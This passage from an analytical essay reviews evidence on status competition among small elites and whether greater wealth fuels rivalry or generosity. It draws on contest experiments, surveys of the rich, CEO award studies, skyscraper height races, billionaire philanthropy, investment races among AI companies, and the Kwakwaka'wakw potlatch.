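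That estimate leaves out players who bought nothing and players who spent everything. Excluding the second group matters because people who always spend everything spend more whenever they earn more. The first ten rounds also fit the pattern less closely. Across all players in those rounds, 10 extra tokens of earnings went with 0.9 extra tokens of display. Average spending in those rounds was about 3 tokens out of 25, so constant-share demand would predict an increase of about 1.2, which is well within the estimate's margin of error. However, some players skipped the slider task and so had nothing to spend, which pushes the estimate up for reasons unrelated to status.

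A more basic difficulty is that the computer paid out only one round in 15, so 10 extra tokens made a player richer by about 33 pence on average. A student who spent a constant share of her total wealth on display would hardly change her spending over 33 pence. The result is decent evidence that people do not spend a fixed fraction of what they have just earned in a game, but little evidence of what they would do if everything they owned doubled in value.

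In all the models that Freer and colleagues compared, an unspent token is worth the same to a player however many she has left. This assumption is safe for small sums of money, because people don't tire of having another pound. Forethought's formula applies the same assumption to concern for others, where it is much less certain.

### How strongly players responded to one another

Freer and colleagues conclude that players responded roughly one for one to the average purchase of the other three, a response slope of about 1. Their pooled estimates run from 0.75 to 1.44. In Richardson's equations, a race settles if the slope is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1, so the estimates are consistent with either outcome. If everyone in a group responded to the average with a slope of 0.75, display would settle at four times what the members would have bought without responding to one another.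 At 0.94, another of the estimates, it would settle at about 17 times that amount. At 1.44, it would climb until people ran out of tokens.

The highest estimate is misleading by itself because the calculation also includes a second effect. A player's predicted spending rises by 1.44 for each unit of the others' average, but falls by 1.53 for each unit of L, which is one third of the total spent by those who had bought more than the player. Freer and colleagues do not calculate the combined effect for each rank, but it follows from these figures. If the other three players each buy one more decal, their average rises by 1. The top buyer has nobody above her, so L stays at zero and her predicted purchases rise by 1.44. For the player in second place, L rises by a third, so predicted purchases rise by 0.93 (1.44 − 0.51). For the player in last place, L rises by 1, so predicted purchases fall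 by 0.09 (1.44 − 1.53).

| Place before any revision | All groups | Groups with usernames | Anonymous groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.44 | 1.27 | 2.19 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| Third | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Fourth, but still buying | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

On these figures, players buy more mainly in response to those ranked below them. If the lowest buyer adds one decal, the player in third place adds nearly half a decal, the one in second about two thirds and the leader about one. The increases then stop, because those behind hardly react when the leader buys more. Schroyen and Treich's model of unequal contests has a similar pattern. A small elite that behaved like this would not spend without limit, even though its leader's slope was well above one.

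But the differences between places may arise partly because each player's place depends on her own first purchase, which she seldom changed. Someone who buys 20 decals on a whim will usually have nobody above her, while someone who buys 2 will usually have somebody. Large purchases would therefore go together with a low L even if no player had reacted to any other. The model that Freer and colleagues prefer does not predict the differences either. In that model, if all the others increase their purchases by the same amount, a buyer in any place increases hers by that amount too.

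A safer estimate uses only the 63 purchases that players actively revised, and measures the spread of the others' purchases without reference to the player's own place. It gives a slope of 0.76, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.3 to 1.2. The course of the game also points to a slope below one. If spending had grown each round at the rate implied by a slope of 1.44, it would have quadrupled between rounds 11 and 15. It stayed roughly level, though five rounds is a short period.

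### Fewer rivals

Every player in the Essex experiment had three rivals, so the experiment cannot show whether having fewer rivals makes people more competitive. Garcia and Tor (2009) argue in *The N-Effect* that it does. They gave 74 University of Michigan students an easy quiz. Some students thought they were competing against 10 people and others against 100, but all were promised $5 if they finished in the fastest 20 per cent. Those who thought they had 10 competitors took 29 seconds on average, and the others took 33.

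Garcia and Tor suggest that people feel less competitive in larger groups because they can compare themselves with a few others but not with a crowd. When students imagined a job interview with one place for every five candidates, they rated their competitive feelings towards another candidate at 4.4 on a six-point scale with 10 candidates and 3.2 with 100. For an imagined race, the effect was clear among people who habitually compare themselves with others and weak among the rest.

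The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference in quiz times is barely statistically significant, and small psychology studies from that period have often failed when other researchers repeated them. In another questionnaire, students also thought the prize would be easier to win against 10 people than against 10,000, even though the odds were identical. The smallest group in any experiment had about 10 competitors, so the experiments did not test whether three rivals compete harder than eight.

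Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, tested how the number of players affects spending in contests for money. As in Version A, a player's chance of winning equaled her share of total spending. The prize was 1,000 tokens, worth $10, and each player had 1,200 tokens to spend in each of ten rounds. For people who care only about money, theory predicts that each player will spend 250 tokens with two players, 188 with four and 99 with nine. The actual averages were 331, 300 and 326.

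Players overspent in contests of every size, and each spent about as much whether they had few rivals or many. Total waste was greatest in the largest groups, where nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize. The lower total waste in smaller groups seems reassuring for a small elite, but the players changed opponents at random every round, so they could not form grudges or reach an understanding.

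Lim and colleagues explain overspending as the result of mistakes, whereas some economists have explained it by saying that people enjoy winning for its own sake. When players in two-player contests changed their spending, they moved it in the more profitable direction 65 per cent of the time. In nine-player contests they did so 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A model of noisy decisions fitted the spending in all three group sizes well without assuming that players enjoy winning.

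*Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2021) examined repeated contests between the same rivals, as would occur in an elite. The 180 student participants competed in groups of two or three for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. Some kept the same rivals throughout, while others changed rivals every round.

| | Predicted spending | Same rivals throughout | New rivals every round |
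|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 45 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| Three players | 40 | 59.6 | 56.5 |

Pairs who stayed together held back a little in their bidding, but groups of three did not. Baik and colleagues think this is because each member of a pair can match the other's low bids and punish high ones by bidding high. In a group of three, punishing one rival also hits the other, who may have bid low. Restraint in the pairs seems to have weakened after round 20, when there was little future cooperation left to protect.

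Going from two rivals to three may therefore matter more than going from three to nine. This may not hold for princes or billionaires, who, unlike the students, can talk to one another, sign agreements and punish a single rival. Baik and colleagues also mention an earlier tournament experiment by Vandegrift and Yavas in which players could sabotage one another. Both effort and sabotage fell when players kept the same opponents.

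The effect of group size on effort may also depend on luck. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* reports laboratory and field experiments that supported a theory in which having more competitors makes people try harder if very lucky breaks are fairly common and less hard if they are rare. Whether a small group competes more fiercely than a large one therefore probably varies, even when the desire to win is the same in both.

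### Near the top

Members of a small elite all rank close to first place, and Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez (2006), in *Ranks and rivals*, found that people cooperate less with rivals when both are near the top. Participants were less willing to accept a deal that was good for both sides when they and their rival ranked second and third than when they ranked 202nd and 203rd. Cooperation also fell near the bottom of a ranking and near a meaningful threshold in the middle.

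*The Psychology of Competition* (Garcia, Tor and Schiff, 2013) describes research in which people chose between $500 each for themselves and a rival, or $600 for themselves and $800 for the rival. Those near the top of a ranking were more inclined than those in the middle to choose the equal split, giving up $100 to keep $300 from the rival. The choice was hypothetical, and people may be more spiteful with imaginary money. But Vandegrift and Holaday later found the same pattern in an experiment in which the more profitable option also required extra effort.

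People near the top may even harm a rival. Garcia and colleagues describe experiments by Poortvliet, who falsely told participants that they had ranked 4th, 51st or 96th out of 100 in a survival exercise and paired them with someone ranked one place lower. Among people who were keen to outperform others, those near the top and those near the bottom were less willing to share information than those in the middle. When Poortvliet let people damage their partner's performance, the same two groups were more willing to do so. Everyone in an elite of four is close to the top, the bottom or both, so this pattern could apply to all of them.

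These findings seem hard to reconcile with the decals, where buyers appeared to care about the size of the gaps. Garcia and Tor (2007), in *Rankings, standards, and competition*, found that rivals near the top became competitive when one threatened to overtake the other in the ranking, but not when one merely did worse on a single task. Perhaps people care about whichever measure they are shown, since the Essex players saw numbers of decals and people in the ranking studies saw numbered places. If that is right, an elite whose members compare titles would spend less than one whose members compare the height of their towers, though nobody has yet tested the two kinds of display side by side.

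Garcia and colleagues report in their review that competitiveness near the top falls sharply once people are certain which of two rivals ranks higher. Garcia and Tor also found that rivals near the top would accept a deal that let the other overtake them if it moved them closer to first place. An elite with a settled order of precedence might therefore quarrel less than one whose order is always in doubt, and some of its members might accept a lower rank now in return for a higher one later.

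Rivals who represent a group may find it harder to accept a deal that benefits both sides but favours the other. In another experiment that Garcia and colleagues describe, University of Michigan students imagined travelling with a party from Harvard. They could recommend a one-star motel for everyone, or a two-star hotel for their own side and a four-star hotel for Harvard. They were less likely to choose the better hotels than students who were told that both groups came from Michigan. The motel's only advantage was that Harvard would have to stay there too. Rulers and heads of great families compete on behalf of others as well as themselves, so they may be tempted to refuse such deals more often than private collectors are.

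A shared past also changes how people compete. In *When Rivalry Backfires* (2026), Grad, Riedl and Kilduff studied 16,846 software developers on a platform that holds programming contests and assigns entrants at random to temporary groups. They inferred the strength of each rivalry from earlier contests, including how often two developers had met and how close their results had been. Because assignment was random, developers could not choose to face old rivals on days when they felt sharp.

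On average, developers performed better in groups with more rivalry. The more skilled benefited more, while the less skilled and those at risk of losing status performed worse. Grad and colleagues attribute this to rivalry making people eager to gain something, which suits a confident expert but conflicts with the caution of someone trying not to lose status.

This is some of the most relevant evidence about known rivals, because members of a small elite have usually competed with one another for years. It covers more than 4.6 million encounters between competitors in real contests, where they had reputations to protect. But the researchers measured performance, and a developer who writes worse code under pressure may be trying harder than ever. A ruler who fears losing first place only has to order a bigger palace, so pressure cannot impair his performance in the same way. The findings support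 the view that a history of close contests makes people feel that more is at stake, but they don't show that anxious rivals spend less.

### From pocket money to fortunes

Rank was very cheap in the laboratory. A player in Essex who spent 25 tokens on decals gave up £12.50 if the computer picked that round and nothing otherwise, so the average cost was 83 pence. Some people may buy rank at that price but would never spend a serious share of their wealth on it. On the other hand, a decal is a dull status good, and someone who ignores a disappearing logo might still care a great deal about owning the tallest building in the world.

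A field experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2018), which Freer and colleagues cite, studied platinum credit cards, a product that people already wanted. Demand persisted when the cards had no practical advantage, and holders tended to use them where others could see. This confirms that people seek status symbols outside the laboratory. But a card is a small purchase, and it usually marks its owner as a member of a class, whereas members of a small elite compete for rank within one. In a laboratory study by Banuri and Nguyen (2023), which Freer and colleagues also mention, people borrowed more to signal status when others could observe them. Budgets may therefore limit display less than they do in the contest models.

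Students may also care more or less about rank than the very rich do, and it is hard to guess which. Some people may have built fortunes because they could not bear to come second, while an heir may never have had to compete. People who have spent decades at the top may have grown used to their rank or organised their lives around it. An hour-long experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because its participants part as strangers and the winners cannot pass on their rank.

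In all of the spending experiments, players could keep what they did not spend on the contest but could not use it within the game to help anyone else. Being able to help others made an enormous difference in the contest models, as Version B showed. A researcher could test this cheaply by letting players in the decal game give their unspent tokens to a charity and making some players a hundred times richer than others. If the richer players spent the same share of their budgets on display as the poorer ones even with the charity available, there would be much less reason to hope that abundance leads to generosity.

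## What today's rich and powerful say and do

Evidence about people with real fortunes and real power comes mostly from surveys and from records of what they buy, build and give away.

### How much people say is enough

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Most Americans, however, wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get.

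Bain and Bongiorno did not mention anyone else's wealth, so their question mostly measured what Keynes called absolute needs. For those needs, their result supports the hope that the rich will run out of selfish uses for money. Someone whose ideal life costs $10 million and who comes into $10 billion has 99.9 per cent of it left over. But a person who would be content with $10 million among ordinary neighbours might not be if her only peers had $10 billion each.

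Bain explains in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that the highest possible answer, $100 billion, would have made the respondent the richest person in the world at the time. Fewer than a quarter of people chose it. Some of them may have wanted unlimited money, but others may have wanted to be the richest, in which case $100 billion would satisfy them only until somebody else had $101 billion.

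The members of a small elite are also unlikely to be a random sample of the public. People with unlimited wants valued power, success and independence more, which probably makes them more likely to reach the top. If 20 per cent of a population had unlimited wants, and they were ten times as likely as everyone else to become extremely rich, they would make up 71 per cent of the extremely rich. An elite of five would then have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one person with unlimited wants, compared with 67 per cent if the five were chosen at random. Even one such member can matter a great deal if the others don't want to fall behind.

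The factor of ten is only an illustration, and some things reduce it. Heirs did not have to compete for their fortunes, and luck plays a large part in the biggest ones. People with unlimited wants also tended to be young, whereas most people who build a fortune take decades and may want less by the time they have it.

Bain also describes a new analysis of an American survey from 1975 to 1991. The survey gave people a list of ten goods, such as a holiday home or a second car, and asked which they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin had concluded from it that wants grow as fast as incomes, so that people always want about two more goods than they have. Using all the participants and their reported incomes, Bain and Bongiorno found that richer people had fewer unmet wants and that many had none. Only about half said that they wanted a lot of money. This is good evidence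 that many people's ordinary wants run out, but the list did not include a top position of any kind.

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, used a survey of 2,026 people in 17 countries who were worth at least $1 million. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and some also said how much richer they would have to be to reach a perfect 10. About 27 per cent said ten times richer, 25 per cent five times and 23 per cent twice. The answers hardly differed between people with $1 million and people with more than $10 million.

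The survey may not show that people always want several times what they have, which would mean that no fortune is ever enough. The survey company offered only multiples of current wealth as answers, and people may choose a similar place on such a scale whatever they own. It also asked this only of people who had rated their happiness at 8 or below and who thought that more money would help. When it asked a larger group how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point, the most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that no increase would. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this could mean either that those people had enough or that no realistic sum would make a difference.

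More money seems to have made these millionaires only slightly happier. Average happiness ratings in the four wealth groups ranged from 7.7 to 8.0, and only people with more than $10 million were reliably happier than those with $1 million to $2 million. Donnelly and colleagues suggest status as one possible reason for the difference but had no data to test this.

In 1985, Diener, Horwitz and Emmons published a study of 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, each worth over $125 million. The respondents believed that money made them happier when they used it to help others, and that it gave them more freedom to choose their friends and leisure activities. This is one of the few surveys of people near the very top, and its findings fit the hope that they are not driven by rivalry. But people who want to be richer than a rival may not admit it to a researcher, or even to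 themselves.

### Giving up income to be ahead

Researchers can ask about rank more directly by making people choose between more money and a higher rank. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway popularized this method with a survey at Harvard in 1998. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias quoted two questions of the same type. In the first, 33 per cent of people would rather earn $50,000 when others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 when others earned $200,000. In the second, all the incomes were four times as high, and 48 per cent chose the higher rank.

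In both questions, being ahead meant giving up half of one's income to earn twice as much as others instead of half as much. If every doubling of income added the same satisfaction, about as many people should have chosen this in the second question as in the first. More chose it in the second, which suggests that extra consumption loses its appeal faster than that. In Schroyen and Treich's contest model, richer rivals then spend a larger share of their wealth on display. The answers are only weak evidence, because the choices were hypothetical and "others" meant society in general instead of a few known rivals.

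Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked a large sample of Germans questions of this kind. Respondents chose to be ahead most often when the question was about household income or their children's IQ, and people who habitually compare themselves with others chose it more often. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* casts doubt on the whole method, arguing that the answers depend on survey design and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The choices rich people make therefore deserve more attention than their survey answers.

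### Chief executives who miss an award

American business magazines give awards to chief executives, and each award raises the winner's standing above that of close competitors. In *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017) studied competing chief executives, whose firms sold products similar to the winner's, and compared how many other companies they bought before and after the award.

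Rice Business, in *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions*, reports that after CEOs failed to win an award, the number of acquisitions their firms made rose by 8.2 per cent more than at comparison firms, and the value of those acquisitions rose by 70.9 per cent more. So the main change was that the deals got bigger. Investors reacted less favourably to these deals than to the ones the same executives had made before the award. The increase was largest among executives who had been likely to win but had not, which fits the laboratory finding that people compete harder near the top.

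Shi and colleagues think the executives wanted to regain status, since a large acquisition attracts attention at once while better results take years. There are other explanations. *Beware “CEO Award Envy”*, an article in the trade magazine *Chief Executive*, points out that if the winner earned the award by expanding, competitors would have to expand too. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory?*, a study of 857 American companies, found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who had won no award if a competitor's chief executive had won one. An executive who makes a large acquisition soon after a rival wins an award may therefore be trying to keep her job.

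The evidence about near-winners seems to favour status as the explanation, because executives who had little chance of an award had less reason to feel slighted. But the researchers, quoted in *“Thirsty” Executives?* (Jenkins, 2017), say they estimated each executive's chance of winning partly from the number of acquisitions in the previous two years. Some of the near-winners may therefore have already been in the habit of buying companies.

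These contests do not always harm outsiders. *Competing with Superstars* (2016) found that after an award, the shares of the winner's competitors did well, and those firms took more risks, innovated more and improved their operating results. The two findings are compatible, since an executive stung by a rival's success might both work harder to improve the firm and overpay for acquisitions.

Chief executives make acquisitions with their shareholders' money, which limits what the study can show about private fortunes. Freeman News' *CEOs' zeal for acquisitions flags when their own money is at stake* (2010) describes research on the difference between spending shareholders' money and spending one's own. A chief executive can justify higher pay when her firm becomes larger and more complex, and new grants of shares and options can protect her from the cost of a bad deal. A billionaire who outbids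 a rival with his own money has no such protection. But rulers usually spend public money, so they may be more like the chief executives than the billionaire.

### What a place in the table is worth

*Rank vs Money* (Doukas, Raymond and Shvets, 2024) estimated how much money about 530 store managers at a food and drink chain would give up for rank. Every quarter the firm ranked its managers on profit, service and two other measures, sent everyone the tables, and paid bonuses based on them. It divided each table into bands and gave everyone in a band the same score, so climbing one place affected a manager's bonus only if it moved her into a higher band.

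Doukas and colleagues studied how managers responded to the provisional tables two weeks before the end of the quarter. Those who had fallen behind on a measure improved on it, even when this did not increase their bonus. Managers behind on service brought in more staff, while those behind on profit got more output from the staff they had. They seem to have cared about their place in the table for its own sake, though a good place may also have helped their careers.

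Moving from the bottom of the firm's ranking to the top was worth up to $4,500 a year to the average manager, or 48 per cent of her annual bonus. Bonuses averaged about 20 per cent of base salary, so the move was worth up to about a tenth of base salary. That is substantial, but far less than most of a manager's income.

Each place gained was also worth less to the managers than the one before, so they cared most about escaping the bottom of the table. If the same pattern held in a small elite, moving from second to first would matter least, but it may well not hold. The national table listed at least 180 managers, most of whom could never expect to lead it, and people who have spent their lives competing for first place probably see second place differently.

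### The race to build the tallest tower

Skyscraper builders spend much larger sums, and anyone can see who is winning. They also have ordinary commercial reasons to build high. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Skyscrapers*, Helsley and Strange (2007) added a prize for having the tallest building to a standard model of profit-seeking builders. The result is an all-pay auction in which builders bid by adding unprofitable floors. If they choose their heights at the same time, only the builder who values the prize most can expect a net gain, and the cost of winning offsets part of the prize's value. If they build in turn, the leader builds high enough that it is pointless for anyone else to compete.

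The main example is New York at the end of the 1920s. Walter Chrysler, who had made his fortune in cars, planned a tower of 809 feet. The builders of the Manhattan Company Building on Wall Street then announced one of 840 feet. Their architect, Craig Severance, was a former partner and bitter competitor of Chrysler's architect, William Van Alen. Chrysler raised his plan to 925 feet, and the Wall Street builders added four storeys to reach 927. They thought they had won, because Chrysler's steel frame was already complete. But Van Alen had secretly replaced the planned dome with a spire, which took the building to 1,048 feet.

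Meanwhile, a group of investors was planning the Empire State Building. They increased its height to 1,050 feet, then worried that Chrysler would find a way to make his building a little taller. So they put a mooring mast for airships on top, which brought it to 1,250 feet. Helsley and Strange find it hard to believe that anyone seriously meant to moor an airship there.

The height margins suggest that the builders cared more about being tallest than about how much taller they were. The Wall Street builders settled for a two-foot lead when they believed that Chrysler could not respond. The investors in the Empire State Building feared that he could still build higher, so they wanted a lead of 200 feet to protect first place, as in the version of the model in which builders take turns. Chrysler's last addition was also meant to beat the Eiffel Tower, which he had told Van Alen to surpass.

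Even then, rivalry may have accounted for only a modest part of the spending. The mast, the least practical part of the Empire State Building, cost more than $750,000. Ahlfeldt and Barr, two economists who have reviewed the research on skyscrapers, put the total cost of the building and its land at $50 million. The mast therefore accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the total, though the investors also added floors to get past Chrysler. Many floors stood empty during the Depression, and people called it the Empty State Building. By 1950, however, its annual net operating income exceeded 10 per cent of its inflation-adjusted cost.

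High rank could also be profitable. Frank Woolworth, whose building held the record before Chrysler's, told his builder that the publicity from having the world's tallest building would outweigh any losses on rent. If he was right, he had a business reason to build higher than his rivals even if he did not care about beating them.

The economist Jason Barr, who has looked for height competition in larger datasets, argues in Barr (2018) that the New York building boom of the 1920s had little to do with tycoons' egos. Most builders were local businessmen such as Abraham Lefcourt, who had started in the clothing trade and put up 31 commercial buildings between 1910 and 1930. They built because office rents, adjusted for inflation, were at a record high. Chrysler, who paid for his tower himself rather than through his car company, was unusual.

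Barr (2012), in *Skyscraper Height*, found that the height of New York skyscrapers over the twentieth century depended partly on the height of surrounding buildings, and more strongly during booms. Builders may compete harder when they have more money, but developers with neighbouring sites also tend to see the same opportunities. Barr (2010), in *Skyscrapers and Skylines*, also found signs that builders in New York and Chicago responded to one another between 1885 and 2007.

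Ahlfeldt and Barr doubt that many builders try to shut out their rivals as Helsley and Strange describe. Half of the buildings that have been the world's tallest held the title for six years or less, and by 2015 only three had kept it for more than a decade. They conclude that the vast majority of tall buildings make economic sense. Short reigns are good evidence that builders rarely deter their rivals, but weaker evidence that builders have no rivals. In New York's intense race, for example, two of the three record-holders kept the title for about a year or less.

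Ahlfeldt and Barr's figures can also be used to test roughly whether display keeps pace with wealth. The height of the tallest building completed each year has grown by about 1.3 per cent a year since 1900, while the world economy has grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1960. At those rates, height doubles in about 54 years and output in 22. Height is an imperfect measure of spending, because each extra floor costs more than the last and better technology has made tall buildings cheaper. Still, builders do not seem to have spent a growing share of the world's wealth on the tallest buildings.

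The clearest evidence that builders care about rank comes from China. *The economics of China's between-city height competition* uses data on skyscrapers built between 2004 and 2019 to compare each city's tallest building with a rival city's. Cities slightly behind their rival were more likely to build a new tallest building than cities slightly ahead, and the probability jumped at the point where the two heights were equal. A difference of a few metres has almost no effect on rents or on the size of a lead, but it decides which city ranks higher.

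City officials may still want the tallest building because it benefits them personally. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Building Tall, Falling Short*, found that Chinese local governments often subsidise skyscrapers by selling the land cheaply, and that they have political incentives to do this. The subsidies brought few long-term benefits, largely because the buildings did not suit local conditions. If officials want tall towers to help their careers, the contest could end when their superiors stop rewarding them for building them.

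The contest to have the world's tallest building has lasted partly because new rivals keep joining. Barr (2020) traces the record from New York to Chicago in 1973, then to Kuala Lumpur, Taipei and Dubai, and says that New York has dropped out of the contest it started. A closed elite would have no newcomers to replace a member who lost interest, so its contests might die out sooner.

### Fortunes, rich lists and giving

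Billionaires can compete for status by building towers, which uses steel and labour, but they can also compete by keeping their money. Magazines rank the richest people by wealth, so a fortune can display status without being spent, and giving some of it away may lower its owner's rank.

In 1996 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, complained that the super-rich were reluctant to give because they were afraid of slipping down the Forbes rich list. He wanted a list of the biggest donors to compete with it. The online magazine Slate began publishing one that year, and in 1997 Turner promised $1 billion to support the United Nations. His argument resembles the contest model in which competing by giving turned the worst case for outsiders into the best. But Turner was one unusually outspoken donor, and a list of large gifts cannot show how many the donors would have made without it.

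A rich list probably discourages giving more when the fortunes on it are close together. Someone with $100 billion whose nearest rival has $90 billion can give away almost $10 billion and keep her place. If the rival has $99.9 billion, she can give away just under $100 million. If everyone on the list promised to give away half their wealth at the same time, no one would lose their place by keeping the promise. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, promise to give away most of their wealth, but each can choose when, including after death.

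So far, billionaires as a group give little relative to what they have. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion and their giving at around $50 billion a year. If their investments earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, their income is $800 billion and they give away about 6 per cent of it, or 0.3 per cent of their wealth. Forethought also finds very little correlation today between people's wealth and the proportion of their money they give, and says the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. If rising wealth were already exhausting people's selfish desires, billionaires should be giving a much larger share than everyone else.

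These figures count against the hope, but they do not show that rivalry is to blame. A founder may keep shares to retain control of a company. Other billionaires may plan to give later, want to leave the money to their children, distrust charities or not care much about strangers. These motives would produce a low rate of giving even without rivalry. If billionaires leave their money to charity when they die, rivalry will only have delayed the benefit to others.

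Researchers could separate rivalry from these other motives with the method used on Chinese towers. If billionaires care about their place on the list, those who are barely ahead of the next person should give away less than those with a wider lead. Yacht lengths are public, so researchers could run a similar test on them. If owners care about rank, an unusual number of new yachts should be slightly longer than the one that held the record when the owner placed the order, a pattern that a wish for more cabins would not explain.

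### Rival AI companies

The most expensive rivalry among a few actors today is probably between the companies developing advanced AI. Throughout 2025 and 2026 they spent more and more on chips, data centres and researchers, and watched one another closely. This looks like the escalation Richardson described in arms races, but at least three motives would produce it.

AI companies could have three motives for matching each other's spending. The first is profit. If the company with the best model wins most of the customers, each has to match the others' investment even if its managers have no interest in prestige. The second is fear of what a competitor might do with powerful AI, or of having no influence over how it develops. The third is the wish to be first. Under all three, one company will spend more when another does, so a large increase in response to a rival's spending doesn't show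 which motive is behind it.

The people involved have left some evidence of their motives, but it is hard to interpret. In a 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others later that year. Altman may have been worried about Google having so much power, or he may have wanted to beat it, and he may not have been able to separate the two motives himself. He was also writing to a possible backer, whom a public-spirited reason might persuade.

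The conditions under which the companies would slow down would be better evidence of their motives. A company that wants profit should cut back if customers stop paying for better models, whatever its rivals do. One that acts out of fear should welcome a verifiable agreement to slow down, but one whose leaders want to be first might refuse if the agreement kept them in second place.

Even if a desire for rank drives part of the spending, much of the money buys things that other people use. A data centre can serve paying customers whether or not it is the largest, so the AI companies' investment is less wasteful than a contest of pure display. Most of the money also comes from investors, who can withdraw it if the returns disappoint them. Someone rich enough to fund such a contest alone would not face that limit.

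## Competitive gift-giving: the potlatch and the moka

In some societies, leaders have tried to outdo one another by giving things away, whereas tycoons and chief executives compete mostly by building, buying or keeping them. The best-known examples are the potlatch, a ceremony of Indigenous peoples on the Pacific Northwest Coast of North America, and the moka, a system of exchange around Mount Hagen in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. In both places the leading givers were few enough to know one another by name, and within a few generations outside trade gave them far more to give. Their history is therefore some of the best evidence on whether extra wealth satisfies such rivals or intensifies their rivalry.

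### Names, seats and witnesses

The word "potlatch" comes from Chinook Jargon, a trading language in which it meant giving. Most of the research concerns the Kwakwaka'wakw of northern Vancouver Island and the mainland opposite, whom older books call the Kwakiutl. They had separate words for many different ceremonies, as Mauzé, Meillassoux and colleagues (1986) point out in *Boas, les Kwagul et le potlatch*, but European traders called them all potlatches.

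A Kwakwaka'wakw chief told the anthropologist Franz Boas that a strict law required his people to dance and distribute their property. Joseph Masco took the title of his study of the potlatch, *It Is a Strict Law That Bids Us Dance*, from this statement. The word "law" was fair because the Kwakwaka'wakw had no written wills or registers of title, and a potlatch made it publicly known who had inherited what.

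The basic unit of Kwakwaka'wakw society was the numaym, a kin group of perhaps a hundred people that owned fishing sites, hunting grounds, berry patches and a set of noble names. Each name carried privileges, such as a crest to paint on a house or a dance to perform. In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001), the anthropologist David Graeber gives the example of carved feast dishes, whose owners had the right to serve certain foods and to use the places where those foods grew or swam. An heir usually had a claim to a name by birth, but could not use its privileges until he had given a potlatch.

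To prepare for a potlatch, the chief gathered goods from his numaym. He was entitled to part of everyone's food, but he had to ask for prestige goods such as furs and canoes, and people gave according to their rank. He then invited the nobles of other numayms. They sat in order of rank while he displayed his masks and dances and explained his right to them. Finally, he gave each guest a present, starting with the highest ranked.

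The host of a potlatch gave his guests presents to reward them for acting as witnesses. The guests acknowledged his claim by accepting the presents, and he acknowledged theirs by the order in which he gave them. According to Risdale (1997), in *A Discussion of the Potlach and Social Structure*, the anthropologist Homer Barnett saw this recognition as the ceremony's ultimate goal. The host's own kin, who had helped pay for the ceremony, received no gifts.

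A name could outlive its holders. The Gitksan, another people of British Columbia, also hand down chiefly names. *The Names Spread* quotes Ardythe Wilson (Skanu'u), who recalled that three men in turn held the name Delgamuukw during one court case. The first filed the claim in 1984, his nephew made the opening statement in 1987, and the nephew's brother made the closing statement in 1990.

Because most names passed by inheritance, a man could not reach the top rank through generosity alone. Boas reported in 1925 that the Kwakwaka'wakw had 658 "seats", or named places at potlatches, all ranked against one another, although Graeber notes that no two people gave the same ranking. A holder had more control over the "weight" of his name, as the Kwakwaka'wakw called it, which depended on how much wealth he had given away to confirm it. Graeber thinks weight stirred more passion and rivalry than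 rank did. The desire for weight is also harder to satisfy because, unlike rank, weight has no upper limit.

### Loans, coppers and insults

Edward Curtis reported in a 1915 study that the giver at a potlatch could not demand anything back, and that a return gift might be slightly larger or smaller than the original. A chief who insisted on repayment would have lost prestige. Popular accounts often say instead that guests had to give back more than they received. Boas created this impression in an 1897 newspaper article that compared the gifts to loans at interest. He was defending the potlatch against a Canadian law that banned it, and Mauzé and colleagues think he chose terms that would appeal to readers who valued thrift.

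People preparing for a potlatch borrowed at interest. They used the Hudson's Bay Company's woollen blankets as currency because the blankets were all alike. Graeber describes how a chief could start his son's career with 100 blankets, which the boy lent to allies at 100 per cent interest. If he kept lending out everything he was repaid, he would have claims to 200 blankets after one round, 400 after two and 12,800 after seven. The supply of blankets could not keep doubling. Boas noticed that people's total claims far exceeded the existing goods, and that there would be a panic if everyone asked for repayment at once.

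Prices also rose in the trade in coppers, which were shield-shaped sheets of copper about two feet long, each with its own name. Each buyer had to pay more than the last. A chief who owned a copper could sell it to a rival group before a potlatch, and that group would feel obliged to offer an impressive increase. The rivals gained honour by paying a high price, and the chief had more blankets to give away.

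Nobles also used coppers to answer insults. An offended chief might break a valuable copper and give pieces to other chiefs and the T-shaped centre to the man who had offended him. That man lost face unless he broke a copper of equal value. But he could profit by selling the centre to someone who wanted to put the copper back together. A chief determined to deny him that profit showed him the centre and then dropped it in the sea.

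The Carrier, who live further inland, had a gentler version of the same insult. According to *Acculturation in Seven American Indian Tribes*, a 1940 collection of anthropological studies, a Carrier noble could "throw property into the fire" by giving a rival blankets that he was not to return. This shamed the rival for a while and broke off their contest, but it also gave him goods to use at another potlatch. Because such a gift helps the rival reply, someone who wants to weaken him as well as shame him has reason to destroy wealth instead.

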